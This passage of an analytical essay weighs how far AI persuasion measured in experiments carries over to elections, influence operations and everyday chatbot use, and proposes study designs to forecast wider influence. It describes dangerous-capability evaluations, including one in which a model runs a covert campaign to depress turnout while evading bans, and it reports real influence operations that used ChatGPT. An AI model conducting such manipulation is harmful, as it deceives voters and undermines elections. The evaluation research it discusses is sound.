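When simulations get the size of the effect wrong, they probably overestimate spread more often than they underestimate it. Feng and colleagues warn that simulations using agents with low thresholds will overestimate how far a behaviour spreads among people, and Pohl and colleagues cite another study in which AI agents followed advice far more readily than people did. This bias may not hold in every case, since Gemini 1.5 Flash resisted a majority of its peers in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's tests.

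The simulated networks are another source of error. Feng's networks never change, whereas real people can unfollow an account that annoys them. Placing thresholds at random also leaves out the tendency of similar people to be friends, which could help a behaviour spread in one part of a network and block it in another.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) treats the results of its group simulations as hypotheses to test on people, which seems the right way to treat all simulations of this kind. Simulations are good at showing which unknowns a forecast depends on. In the example of the person with ten contacts, counting each artificial contact as half a friend lowers the apparent support from 30 per cent to about 20, and the person no longer joins. A researcher can rerun a simulation with every plausible weight for artificial contacts and see whether the total changes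 much. If it does, only an experiment with people can measure the actual weight, and the same is true of human thresholds and of how long a new opinion lasts.

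## Evidence from elections, influence operations and everyday chatbot use

If chatbots persuaded voters in real campaigns as much as they persuade people in tests, some sign of it should have appeared by now. One commentator argued in November 2026 that none has, and another had predicted in September that AI's real-world influence would stay limited. The evidence so far makes it unlikely that AI campaigning had a large effect on the 2026 US midterm elections, but it is too coarse to detect a small one. It also mostly concerns messages that people didn't ask for, while millions of people now ask chatbots political questions themselves.

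### The case that the effects have not appeared

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects these obstacles to limit good uses as well as bad ones. For example, a chatbot that could persuade smokers to quit would do little good if they ignored it.

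Simon also repeats the estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than traditional campaigning. But if the experts' median estimate of how well advertisements work in real life is right, traditional campaigning is cheaper, which would strengthen Simon's argument.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. The evidence comes from the midterms, covert influence operations and social media. Tadepalli's explanation is that study participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and trust the AI by default. The claim covers only direct communication of arguments and information, not other routes such as an AI that decides what a platform recommends.

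### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, and the Republicans lost heavily. Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Opponents often imitated James Talarico, a Democrat, in deepfakes (realistic fake footage of a real person), but he won the Senate race in Texas.

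The $187 million is a minimum. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that researchers find these advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals. They would probably miss an advertisement with an AI-written script and ordinary footage. The advertisements they did identify made up under 3 per cent of total advertising spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

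These advertisements also had little in common with the conversations in persuasion tests. Campaigns used AI almost exclusively for attacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). One Republican group paid a six-figure sum for an ad campaign in which a fake Talarico in a dress sang a 15-second parody of a show tune. In the contest with human experts, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A 15-second song can't fit that many, so its effect on voters is poor evidence of what a chatbot can do in 15 minutes.

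Campaigns may also have chosen their messages badly. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns using AI to predict how voters would respond to advertisements and a platform of simulated people to forecast public opinion. Pohl and colleagues found that simulated people's ranking of comments by persuasiveness was almost unrelated to the real ranking. If the campaigns' tools had the same weakness, disappointing results could reflect poorly chosen messages as well as public indifference.

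### Why the polls cannot settle it

Tadepalli relies most on a comparison with the polls. If AI messages were changing minds, they should have caused a late swing towards whoever sent them, which pollsters would have partly missed. Republicans sent most of the messages, so they should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

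This reasoning covers only persuasion that happened too late for the polls to measure. The October figures already reflected anything that changed minds in the summer, and groups had spent about two fifths of the $187 million by 4 September.

Pollsters' assumptions about who would vote are a more likely cause of the error. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) calculates that Democrats beat their polling averages from the final three weeks by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998, and attributes most of the error to those assumptions. In Morris's own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14.

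After this adjustment for turnout, the remaining gap is 1.2 points in the Republicans' favour, the direction in which the AI advertisements were meant to move voters. A gap that small could easily be sampling error, so it isn't evidence that the advertisements worked, but the larger miss is no longer a reason to think they failed.

A comparison of three states shows that a polling miss is weak evidence about the effects of any kind of campaigning. From 12 to 25 October, 93 per cent of advertising money in Georgia's Senate race favoured the Democrat, compared with 84 per cent in North Carolina and 33 per cent in Texas. Democrats beat their polls by almost 10 points in Georgia and by about 9 in each of the other two states. The way $89 million of late advertising was split in Texas had no obvious effect on the size of the miss. Three states are a small sample, but the effect of AI advertisements,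 with a much smaller budget, would be even harder to detect.

If AI messages persuaded 0.3 per cent of voters to switch parties, the gap between the parties would change by 0.6 points. That is far less than a typical polling miss, but it could decide a close race. The midterm results make a late AI-driven swing of five or ten points implausible, but they are entirely consistent with one of a few tenths of a point.

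### Texting with voters

AI canvassing by text message was the nearest thing to a persuasion test in the midterms. CBS News describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day using campaign-approved material. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business expect AI to transform campaigning, while others think political texts are annoying whether a person or an AI writes them.

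One campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied at all, a figure that Tadepalli takes from CBS News. Between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If everyone who replied moved by 10 points, the average shift among targeted voters would be

$$0.017 \times 10 = 0.17 \text{ points}$$

If only those who stayed for an hour moved, it would be 0.02 to 0.03 points.

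These numbers don't contradict the persuasion tests, because the reply rate measures uptake. It would have been the same whether the campaign moved its few respondents by 20 points or not at all. It is also in the same range as the 0.9 per cent who held a conversation after seeing Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement on Meta's platforms. The evidence supports Simon's view that attention is scarce, but it doesn't show that chatbots are less persuasive outside the laboratory once someone is talking to them.

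### Covert operations that reached few people

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT, including some run from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

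Like the campaign texts, these operations failed to reach people. The evidence is also old, since the operators used much weaker models than those in the 2026 experiments.

OpenAI can describe only the operations it has caught, and it is less likely to catch those whose accounts pass as ordinary people. Moderators on Reddit, for example, learned about the University of Zurich's AI accounts when the researchers told them, which a government or company running the same accounts would not have done.

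Selection can't explain everything, though, because a huge success would be harder to hide than a modest one. An operation that reached tens of millions of people would attract journalists, rival governments and the platforms' investigators. The published reports are therefore reasonable evidence against enormous covert campaigns, but weak evidence about whether someone has persuaded a few thousand people in one forum.

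Tadepalli also cites an investigation that found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but nobody measured whether they did. Casual observation is unreliable because people notice clumsy bots and mistake good ones for humans. Coordinated accounts might also work by making an opinion look common, and a reader influenced in that way may not remember any particular post.

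### Chatbots that people consult by choice

Campaigns struggle to start conversations, but chatbot users start them unprompted. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans are turning to AI for information about elections. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about half of US adults said they used chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users said they searched for information with them. That is roughly 21 per cent of all adults, although many of their searches have nothing to do with politics.

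Suppose a slight lean in the answers moved each of these people by one percentage point, about the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion in Kalla's field experiment. Average opinion across all adults would move by 0.2 points. To match that by text, a campaign would have to contact nearly every adult and move everyone who replied by more than 10 points.

A persuasion test might record that one-point effect as negligible. Small biases usually do little harm in aggregate because they point in different directions. One friend leans left and another leans right, and across a country their advice roughly evens out. If *n* equally influential advisers have independent leans with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of their average lean is

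$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a million advisers lean independently, with a standard deviation of 10 points around zero, their average lean is typically about 0.01 points from zero. If all their clients instead consult one model with a lean of one point, the average lean is one point, however many clients there are. Splitting the clients equally among five models would typically reduce the average lean only if the models' leans were independent. With a standard deviation of one point around zero, their average would then typically be about 0.45 points from zero. If all five leaned the same way by one point, the average would still be one point.

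Models sometimes have default positions. In the simulations in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, agents facing two rival persuaders settled close to the position that the underlying model gave when prompted alone. McQue reports that chatbots also recommend candidates to voters, but they may simply be matching candidates to what each user says they want. Neither the simulations nor the recommendations establish that the leading models share a lean, meaning that their answers favour the same side even when users don't state their preferences.

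Chatbots can also affect an election without changing anyone's opinion. McQue reports that they get facts about voting wrong. Someone who receives the wrong deadline may fail to vote, and a test of attitudes would not detect this. If one popular model gives the same wrong deadline to everyone in a state, it could keep many people from voting.

### Picking up a chatbot's words

The clearest evidence that everyday chatbot use can change a whole population concerns vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had several GPT models edit texts written by people and identified the words the models added most. "Delve" was at or near the top for the early models. The researchers then searched 824,634 podcast episodes for these words, keeping only unscripted conversation to exclude chatbot text read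 aloud.

For each word, they constructed a synthetic control, which estimates how often people would have said the word if ChatGPT had never existed. The control is a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, with weights chosen to match how the target word's use had changed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The estimated effect is any gap between the word's actual use and the control after the release.

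Thirteen to eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" in 44 per cent more episodes than the control predicted (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63). The increase was about 30 per cent on education and business podcasts and 9 per cent in a sample covering all subjects. Sports podcasts showed a small decline. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although only 13 of those increases were statistically clear.

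Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

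These results show that a change can spread through a population without a campaign, an argument or much awareness among those who change. People might not absorb a chatbot's opinions as easily, because they have no political loyalty to a word like "cup". The researchers could detect the change in speech because ChatGPT's release had a precise date, few other things were making people say "delve", and they had hundreds of thousands of recordings. Elections happen every two years and their results have many causes, so a political effect of similar strength could go unnoticed.

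The rise in the use of "delve" also reversed after about mid-2024, and the word ended 35 per cent below the control in the sample covering all subjects. By then it had become known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less notice, stayed common. People might similarly discount a political lean once they knew about it, as participants did when Orchinik and Rand warned them about persuasion.

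### One source linked to many people

Yakura and colleagues used a voter model to show how a chatbot's preferences could reach people who never use it. Despite the name, a voter model is a general model of copying. Theirs has 2,000 simulated speakers with about six contacts each, and 10 per cent of the speakers initially prefer a particular word. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker usually copies the preference of a random contact. With a probability of 0.005, the speaker instead chooses independently, with a 10 per cent chance of choosing that word.

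The researchers then linked between 0.5 and 10 per cent of the speakers to a hub that always uses the word. For comparison, they ran the model with one speaker who also always used the word but had only the usual six contacts. The hub raised use of the word far more than this speaker did, including among people with no direct link to the hub.

A simplified version that ignores who is linked to whom gives an idea of the size. Let *ε* be the probability of choosing afresh, $p_0$ the share who would choose the word without any influence, and *a* the average chance per step of copying the hub. If a share *f* of speakers have the hub as one of seven contacts, *a* is roughly *f*/7. Fresh choices pull the share using the word towards $p_0$, and the hub pulls it towards 100 per cent, so in the long run the share is about

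$$x = \frac{\varepsilon p_0 + a}{\varepsilon + a}$$

A second hub, linked to an equally large but separate group and always using the alternative word, changes the denominator to *ε* + 2*a*.

| Speakers linked to each hub | Share using the word, one hub | Share using the word, two opposing hubs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 21 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 43 per cent | 31 per cent |
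| 5 per cent | 63 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 77 per cent | 44 per cent |

The stubborn speaker with six contacts would raise the share to about 18 per cent, so the smallest hub is barely more influential than that speaker. The larger hubs are more influential because they have many more contacts, and a popular chatbot has even more.

The result depends heavily on how long people keep what they copy. If speakers chose again ten times as often, the largest hub would raise the share to 30 per cent instead of 77. The lower figure may be more accurate for political opinions acquired from a chatbot, which fade considerably within a month. The model also assumes simple contagion, in which one contact is enough to pass on a view, so it would overstate the spread of views that people adopt only after hearing them from several contacts.

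### When rivals cancel out

Opposing campaigns can each have a large effect yet leave average opinion unchanged. Suppose one campaign's chatbot moves people by 14 points and reaches 3 per cent of voters, while its rival's canvassers move people by 7 points and reach 6 per cent. Each campaign shifts average opinion by 0.42 points, but in opposite directions, so the net change is zero. A persuasion test would measure both effects correctly, but its results alone would not show that they cancel out.

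Republican campaigns adopted AI much more eagerly than Democratic ones in 2026, according to Axios, so equal use by both parties can't explain the missing effect. But campaigning without AI could also have offset whatever the AI advertisements achieved. Democrats had ordinary advertisements, volunteers and most of the late advertising money in states such as Georgia.

If people mostly talk to the chatbot on their own side, both camps may also become more extreme while the average stays the same. If both sides persuade everyone equally, the average can instead move towards the less popular side. In the table, two equally connected hubs raise a word's share from 10 per cent to as much as 44 per cent, because most people who copy at random start with the majority word and so have more room to move towards the minority one. Experiments on political persuasion have likewise found the largest shifts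 among people who initially disagreed. Equally persuasive tools may therefore cancel out in an evenly divided electorate but help an unpopular position against a popular one.

A political campaign can see a rival's advertisement and answer it, but a slight slant spread over millions of private chatbot conversations gives it nothing specific to answer. Competition between AI companies doesn't counter the slant either if their leading models share it. A company could sell a chatbot with the opposite slant, but its customers might mostly be people who already held those views.

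Standard persuasion tests don't measure such a lean, because the researchers tell the model which side to argue. One model might move people by 14 points under instruction but answer ordinary questions without favouring a side. Another might move them by only 7 points but favour one party whenever users ask about an election. The first would rank as more dangerous on the test, although only the second would push its users towards one side in everyday use.

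## How evaluations could be designed to forecast wider influence

The companies that build the leading models already test them for persuasion or manipulation, but they mostly measure what a model can do to one person or to a simulated audience. To forecast wider influence, evaluators also need to know how many people would talk to the model without being paid and how much of its argument they would repeat to others. Researchers could measure most of this with existing experimental designs. These designs cost more than a persuasion test, sometimes far more, so evaluators have to decide when the extra expense is worth it.

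### What developers and regulators test now

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it tracks. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now regard persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the capabilities it would research further.

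OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and includes election interference in the definition. It describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks, such as cyberattacks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

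The argument for monitoring after release is partly right, because nobody can observe real exposure and uptake before people have the product. But monitoring has no control group, so it can't measure how much the product changed anyone's opinion. A slight bias in ordinary answers would also be hard to catch by looking for misuse, since no user has misused anything.

The framework also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories must assess. In the framework, OpenAI names this risk but does not set a capability level at which the company would act.

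Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets such a level, also labelled exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds meant to flag a model before it reaches that level.

Google DeepMind's experiments with people provide evidence on the first half of that definition. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine studies that compared a baseline without AI to models with and without explicit instructions to manipulate. Success in one subject area did not predict success in another, and the AI was least effective on health. King notes that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

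The second half of the definition, about severe harm, is a forecast about society. Google recommends only moderately strict security for a model at this level, partly because it expects the harm to come slowly and social defences to be viable. Those expectations depend on how the influence spreads and what opposing persuasion people encounter, which one-on-one experiments don't measure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether a model can run a covert influence campaign. The model gets simulated social media platforms and tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results. It must keep a campaign going for several weeks despite bans and rate limits. In one scenario it tries to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame social divisions.

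A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. The Mythos 5.1 scores fall within Tier 2, Anthropic's upper tier. A Tier 2 model can run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight, and can win people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the test's maximum and Claude played the targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5.1 on the same test.

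Unlike the experiments with people, this test is relevant to exposure, because a campaign that can't keep its accounts open reaches nobody. But a score of 29.5 can't be converted into a number of people reached or persuaded. Pohl and colleagues also found that simulated people's rankings of arguments are almost unrelated to real people's rankings, which is another reason for Anthropic's caution.

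Anthropic also checks for political bias, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing positions. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent for treating both sides with similar depth and quality. This test is more relevant to concerns about everyday chatbot use, but a model could argue equally well for either side on request and still favour one when someone asks a neutral question.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which works with human participants, co-wrote the paper on the petition experiments. In it, Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that studies of AI persuasion urgently need to measure behaviour. They also suspect that the main bottleneck is getting people to engage at all.

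### The case for keeping one-on-one tests

A persuasion test is cheap and quick. Chen and colleagues paid about $2.39 per conversation on Prolific. A company can repeat the same test on every new model, whereas nobody can rerun an election with a different chatbot. Because the issues and the type of participant can stay the same, a difference between two models is easy to interpret.

An individual persuasion test measures a capability, which is one input to the risk of wider influence. The result is useful even though it doesn't predict how much a population's views will change. Most problems arise when people quote a 10-point effect in a test as if it were a national swing.

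If a model scores low at persuading paid participants who read every reply, its arguments probably won't directly persuade distracted people either. The main exceptions are influence that builds up over repeated use and messages that convince people only after they hear them from several sources.

Evaluators still have to run the test well. Chen and colleagues credit an earlier Anthropic study with measuring people's opinions before and after they read an argument, whereas OpenAI relied on perceived persuasiveness. But people who read the human-written arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once, which made the comparison with AI less reliable. Including the same older model in every round would also help, because its score would show whether the participants had changed.

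### Invitations that people can refuse

Chen's team measured uptake on Meta's platforms and persuasion on Prolific, so the two figures come from different people. One study could measure both in the same people. Researchers would recruit people for an ordinary opinion survey without mentioning a chatbot. A week later, they would invite a random half to discuss an issue with a chatbot, without pay. They would later survey everyone again, including those who ignored the invitation.

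The difference between the invited and uninvited halves is the effect of the invitation, *I*. If the invitation does nothing to people who decline it, then

$$I = u \times e, \qquad e = \frac{I}{u}$$

where *u* is uptake and *e* is the effect per conversation. If 5 per cent accept and the invited half ends up 0.5 points higher, the conversation moved those who accepted by 10 points. This *e* describes people who chose to talk, which is the group a forecaster cares about.

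The number of people needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size, so diluting the effect to a twentieth means surveying 400 times as many people. A design that needs fewer people invites everyone, then randomly gives those who open the chat either a persuasive chatbot or one that discusses something neutral. At 5 per cent uptake, this takes only 20 invitations per conversation, but it doesn't measure any effect of the invitation itself, such as annoyance with the sender.

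Researchers comparing two persuasive models should assign each participant to a model before its first message and include everyone who opened the chat in the analysis. A model's writing can affect who stays in the chat but not who opens it. An analysis limited to people who reached the fifth turn would therefore miss the advantage of a model that keeps more people in the chat.

For an assistant that people already use, the equivalent of uptake is how often the subject comes up in conversation, which a company could count in its own logs. In an experiment like Kalla's, this count would help researchers tell whether a small average effect came from weak arguments or from a subject that rarely came up.

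### Actions, delays and rivals

Since attitude change didn't predict petition signing, a test meant to forecast behaviour should record behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured other actions in their first experiment. Participants who talked to the persuasive AI gave 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with it when offered the chance to switch. They also clicked a screen 2.3 more times to raise money, but that difference was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. Measuring several actions is safer because the result for any single one may depend on a quirk of the task or the cause. All of these actions took little money or effort, so they are weak evidence about something like refusing a vaccine.

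Follow-up surveys lose participants. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 3,412 of 5,198 participants completed the survey five weeks later. If the effect were 6 points among those who returned but had vanished among the rest, the average across all participants would be about 4. Actions that leave a record, such as voting in the United States, avoid this problem because researchers can check them without asking anyone to come back.

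The timing of follow-ups also matters, because persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. Researchers could randomly assign each participant one follow-up date, perhaps after a week, a month or six months. This would show how the effect changes over time without asking anyone the same question repeatedly, which might itself affect the answers.

To measure opposing persuasion, a study needs both sides in it. In this invented example, researchers randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot that favours a policy, one that opposes it, both or neither:

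| | No opposing chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting chatbot | 50 | 43 |
| Supporting chatbot | 60 | 56 |

On its own, the supporting chatbot adds 10 points and the opposing one subtracts 7. If the effects added up, people who talked to both would average 53. They average 56, so the opposing chatbot subtracted only 4 points among people who also talked to the supporting one. A forecaster who subtracted one persuasion test's result from the other's would have overestimated how much the two effects cancel out.

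The order of the conversations should be random too, because the last speaker may have an advantage. Researchers would then need to estimate how many people both campaigns reach, since most voters may encounter only one.

### Passing an argument along a chain

A standard test stops when the user closes the chat. Jones and Bergen propose transmission chains, in which people exposed to the persuasion then talk to new people. In one version, Ann would talk to a chatbot, then discuss the issue with Ben, who has had no contact with it, and Ben would discuss it with Carla. In control chains, Ann's chat would be about a neutral topic. The difference between Carla's opinion in the two kinds of chain is the effect that remains after two retellings.

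Suppose the chatbot moves Ann by 10 points, Ann moves Ben by 2 and Ben moves Carla by 0.4. Each retelling keeps a fraction *q* of 0.2. If everyone tells *c* new people, *cq* works like the reproduction number in the epidemic models, and the total spillover for each original user is

$$e \times \frac{cq}{1 - cq}$$

as long as *cq* is below 1. When each person tells one other, that is 2.5 points, spread over everyone further down the chain. When each person tells three, it is 15 points, more than the direct effect. So the chain supplies *q*, but the forecast also depends on *c*. Researchers could ask participants a week later how many people they had talked to about the subject. They could also let Ann and Ben choose from several topics, to see whether the chatbot's subject comes up unprompted.

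Chains could also measure how much of AI's advantage survives the first retelling. Ann might retell a debater's case to Ben more completely than a chatbot's, since she has to remember only a few arguments rather than 37 claims. The chatbot could then be more persuasive than the debater with Ann but less persuasive with Ben.

This design has an ethical advantage because everyone in the chain can consent. Its weakness is that Ann and Ben are usually strangers, while most spillover in the Facebook voting experiments came through close friends. Recruiting pairs of friends would be more realistic but slower.

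### Two sources in place of one

A chain passes a message through one person at a time, so it can't show what happens when someone hears the same thing from two people. To test this, researchers can vary the number of sources while keeping the number of messages fixed. One group hears two arguments from the same person, and another hears the same two arguments from different people. If the second group changes more, the extra source has an effect beyond repetition.

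Replacing one of the people with a chatbot would show whether a chatbot counts as a source. Suppose the chatbot alone convinces 10 per cent of participants and another person alone convinces 10 per cent. If the two effects were independent, hearing from both would convince 19 per cent. If hearing from both convinces 30 per cent, the two reinforce each other.

Another useful condition would have two people make the case and admit that they both got it from the same chatbot. If the admission removes the advantage of having a second person, telling people where an argument came from could slow its spread. Otherwise, disclosure would do little.

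### Randomising groups and then people

The designs so far measure parts of the process, while two-stage randomisation measures the combined result in a real community. A trial in Honduran villages has already shown that it can work. Xu and Forastiere, who reanalyse the Honduran data, trace the standard analysis to a 2008 paper by Hudgens and Halloran.

First, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as workplaces or student residences, to different shares of treated members. Then they randomly choose who gets the treatment within each group. Let $\delta$ be the share treated. Call the average outcome of treated members $\bar{Y}_1(\delta)$ and that of untreated members $\bar{Y}_0(\delta)$. Groups with no treated members provide the baseline, $\bar{Y}_0(0)$. The effects are

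$$\text{Direct effect} = \bar{Y}_1(\delta) - \bar{Y}_0(\delta)$$

$$\text{Spillover} = \bar{Y}_0(\delta) - \bar{Y}_0(0)$$

$$\text{Total effect} = \bar{Y}_1(\delta) - \bar{Y}_0(0)$$

The total effect is the direct effect plus spillover, and it applies to a treated person. A forecaster also wants the change in the whole group's average, known as the overall effect, which is $\delta$ times the direct effect plus spillover. In an invented trial, average support for a policy might look like this:

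| Share with the chatbot | Treated members | Untreated members | Whole group | Direct effect | Spillover | Total effect | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| 25 per cent | 60 | 51 | 53.25 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 3.25 |
| 50 per cent | 62 | 54 | 58 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

As the chatbot spreads from a quarter of the members to half, the direct effect falls from 9 points to 8 because untreated members have also begun to change their minds, but the overall effect more than doubles. Multiplying the 9 points by one half would give a prediction of 4.5 points, which is 3.5 points too low.

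This analysis assumes that people influence one another within groups but not between them. That assumption fits isolated villages better than online communities, whose members overlap. If influence spreads to the untreated groups, it changes the baseline, and the trial underestimates spillover. Xu and Forastiere use an algorithm that finds communities in a friendship network, and similar methods could help divide an online network into fairly separate groups. Their estimators also separate the influence of friends from that of friends of friends, without requiring researchers to assume how these influences combine.

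### Why groups need so many people

Members of a group resemble one another. They read the same local news and hear the same gossip, so the two-hundredth person in a workplace adds less information than a stranger would. With *m* people per group and a within-group correlation of $\rho$, comparisons between groups need a sample larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 200 people per group and a within-group correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5. A group of 200 provides about as much information as 40 unrelated people, and even a group of 1,000 provides only as much as 48. Researchers therefore gain much more precision by adding groups than by enlarging them. The loss of precision from correlation within groups applies to the spillover, total and overall effects, but not to the direct effect, which compares people in the same group.

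Spillover is also usually smaller than the direct effect, which raises the cost further. A common rule of thumb for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *D* is

$$n = \frac{16\sigma^2}{D^2}$$

people in each arm of the trial, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If σ is 20 points, a persuasion test needs just 64 people per arm to detect a 10-point effect. Detecting a 1-point spillover takes 6,400, and the factor of 5 brings this to about 32,000, or 160 groups of 200. Detecting the 4-point spillover in the table takes only 2,000, or ten groups, and a few more in practice because only untreated members count.

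A first trial should therefore compare groups in which no one has a chatbot with groups in which half the members do. Later trials could test smaller shares, but if the first finds no spillover, spillover at those shares is unlikely to be worth measuring.

### From measurements to a range

A spread model can combine these results into a forecast. The invitations show how many people take up the AI, the follow-ups show how long persuasion lasts, and the chains show how much is lost at each retelling. The experiments with two sources show whether the model should include social reinforcement. Because each estimate has a margin of error, the forecast should be a range.

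For a simple example, suppose a campaign's chatbot reaches 30 per cent of adults, and the studies leave the following uncertainty.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 1 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Effect per conversation | 8 points | 12 points |
| Share remaining on polling day | 30 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Spillover for each point of direct effect | 0.2 points | 2 points |

Multiplying all the low values gives a national change of 0.009 points, and multiplying all the high values gives 0.16, about 19 times as much. The estimates are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If the errors are independent and spread evenly in proportional terms, about nine in ten random draws fall between 0.02 and 0.08 points.

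The calculation also shows that measuring uptake would narrow the forecast more than measuring the effect per conversation. The highest forecast would be about 6 times the lowest if researchers knew uptake exactly, but still 12.5 times the lowest if they instead knew the effect per conversation exactly. Another persuasion test would therefore be a poor way to spend money here, even though it is the easiest study to run.

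A fuller model would put simulated people on a realistic network and replace the spillover figure with rules for how they influence one another. This adds assumptions, so modellers would need to check the model against a result that nobody used to build it. They would fit the model to some experiments, publish a forecast for a field trial still under way, and then compare the forecast with the trial's result. Published results such as Kalla's are weaker checks because modellers already know them and may adjust their assumptions until the model reproduces them.

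A single success would prove little, since a wide enough range will include any result. Over ten trials, a 90% range should miss the actual result about once. It should also be narrower than the range from a crude rule, such as multiplying the survey effect by uptake. The modellers should also predict how several AI models or messages will rank by effect, since a forecast can rank them correctly even if it gets the size of the effects wrong.

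### Consent, access and short-lived models

People outside a study can't consent to its effects on them. In a two-stage trial, untreated members can consent to surveys and to possible influence from colleagues, but their families can't. The Zurich experiment on Reddit caused anger because the researchers didn't get consent even from people they could have asked.

Researchers can reduce the harm by asking the whole group's permission, using only accurate arguments, avoiding the months before an election, and choosing subjects on which the change would be welcome, such as checking for high blood pressure. Choosing such subjects weakens the forecast, because people may pass on health advice more readily than a contested political view. Researchers can also assign equal numbers of groups to opposite sides of an issue. This keeps the expected national effect near zero, but it doesn't reduce the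 harm to a person whose friends have all changed their minds. Debriefing participants helps too, but researchers have to wait until after the last follow-up to do it. King writes that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to study manipulation ethically when it involves deeply held beliefs.

An AI company can randomise what its assistant does and count how often users raise a subject, but outside researchers usually have to build their own chatbot or ask the company for permission. A company that finds a large effect also has a commercial reason not to disclose it, so an outside body should be able to see the design in advance and publish the result.

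Money may matter less than either. The large trial above would survey about 64,000 people in two arms. Even if surveying each person cost as much as one of Chen's Prolific conversations, the total would be about $153,000. Recruiting 320 workplaces or villages would be much harder.

New models also come out faster than researchers can complete long follow-up studies. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. A ten-month follow-up that began with Fable 5 would still have had five months left when Fable 5.2 came out.

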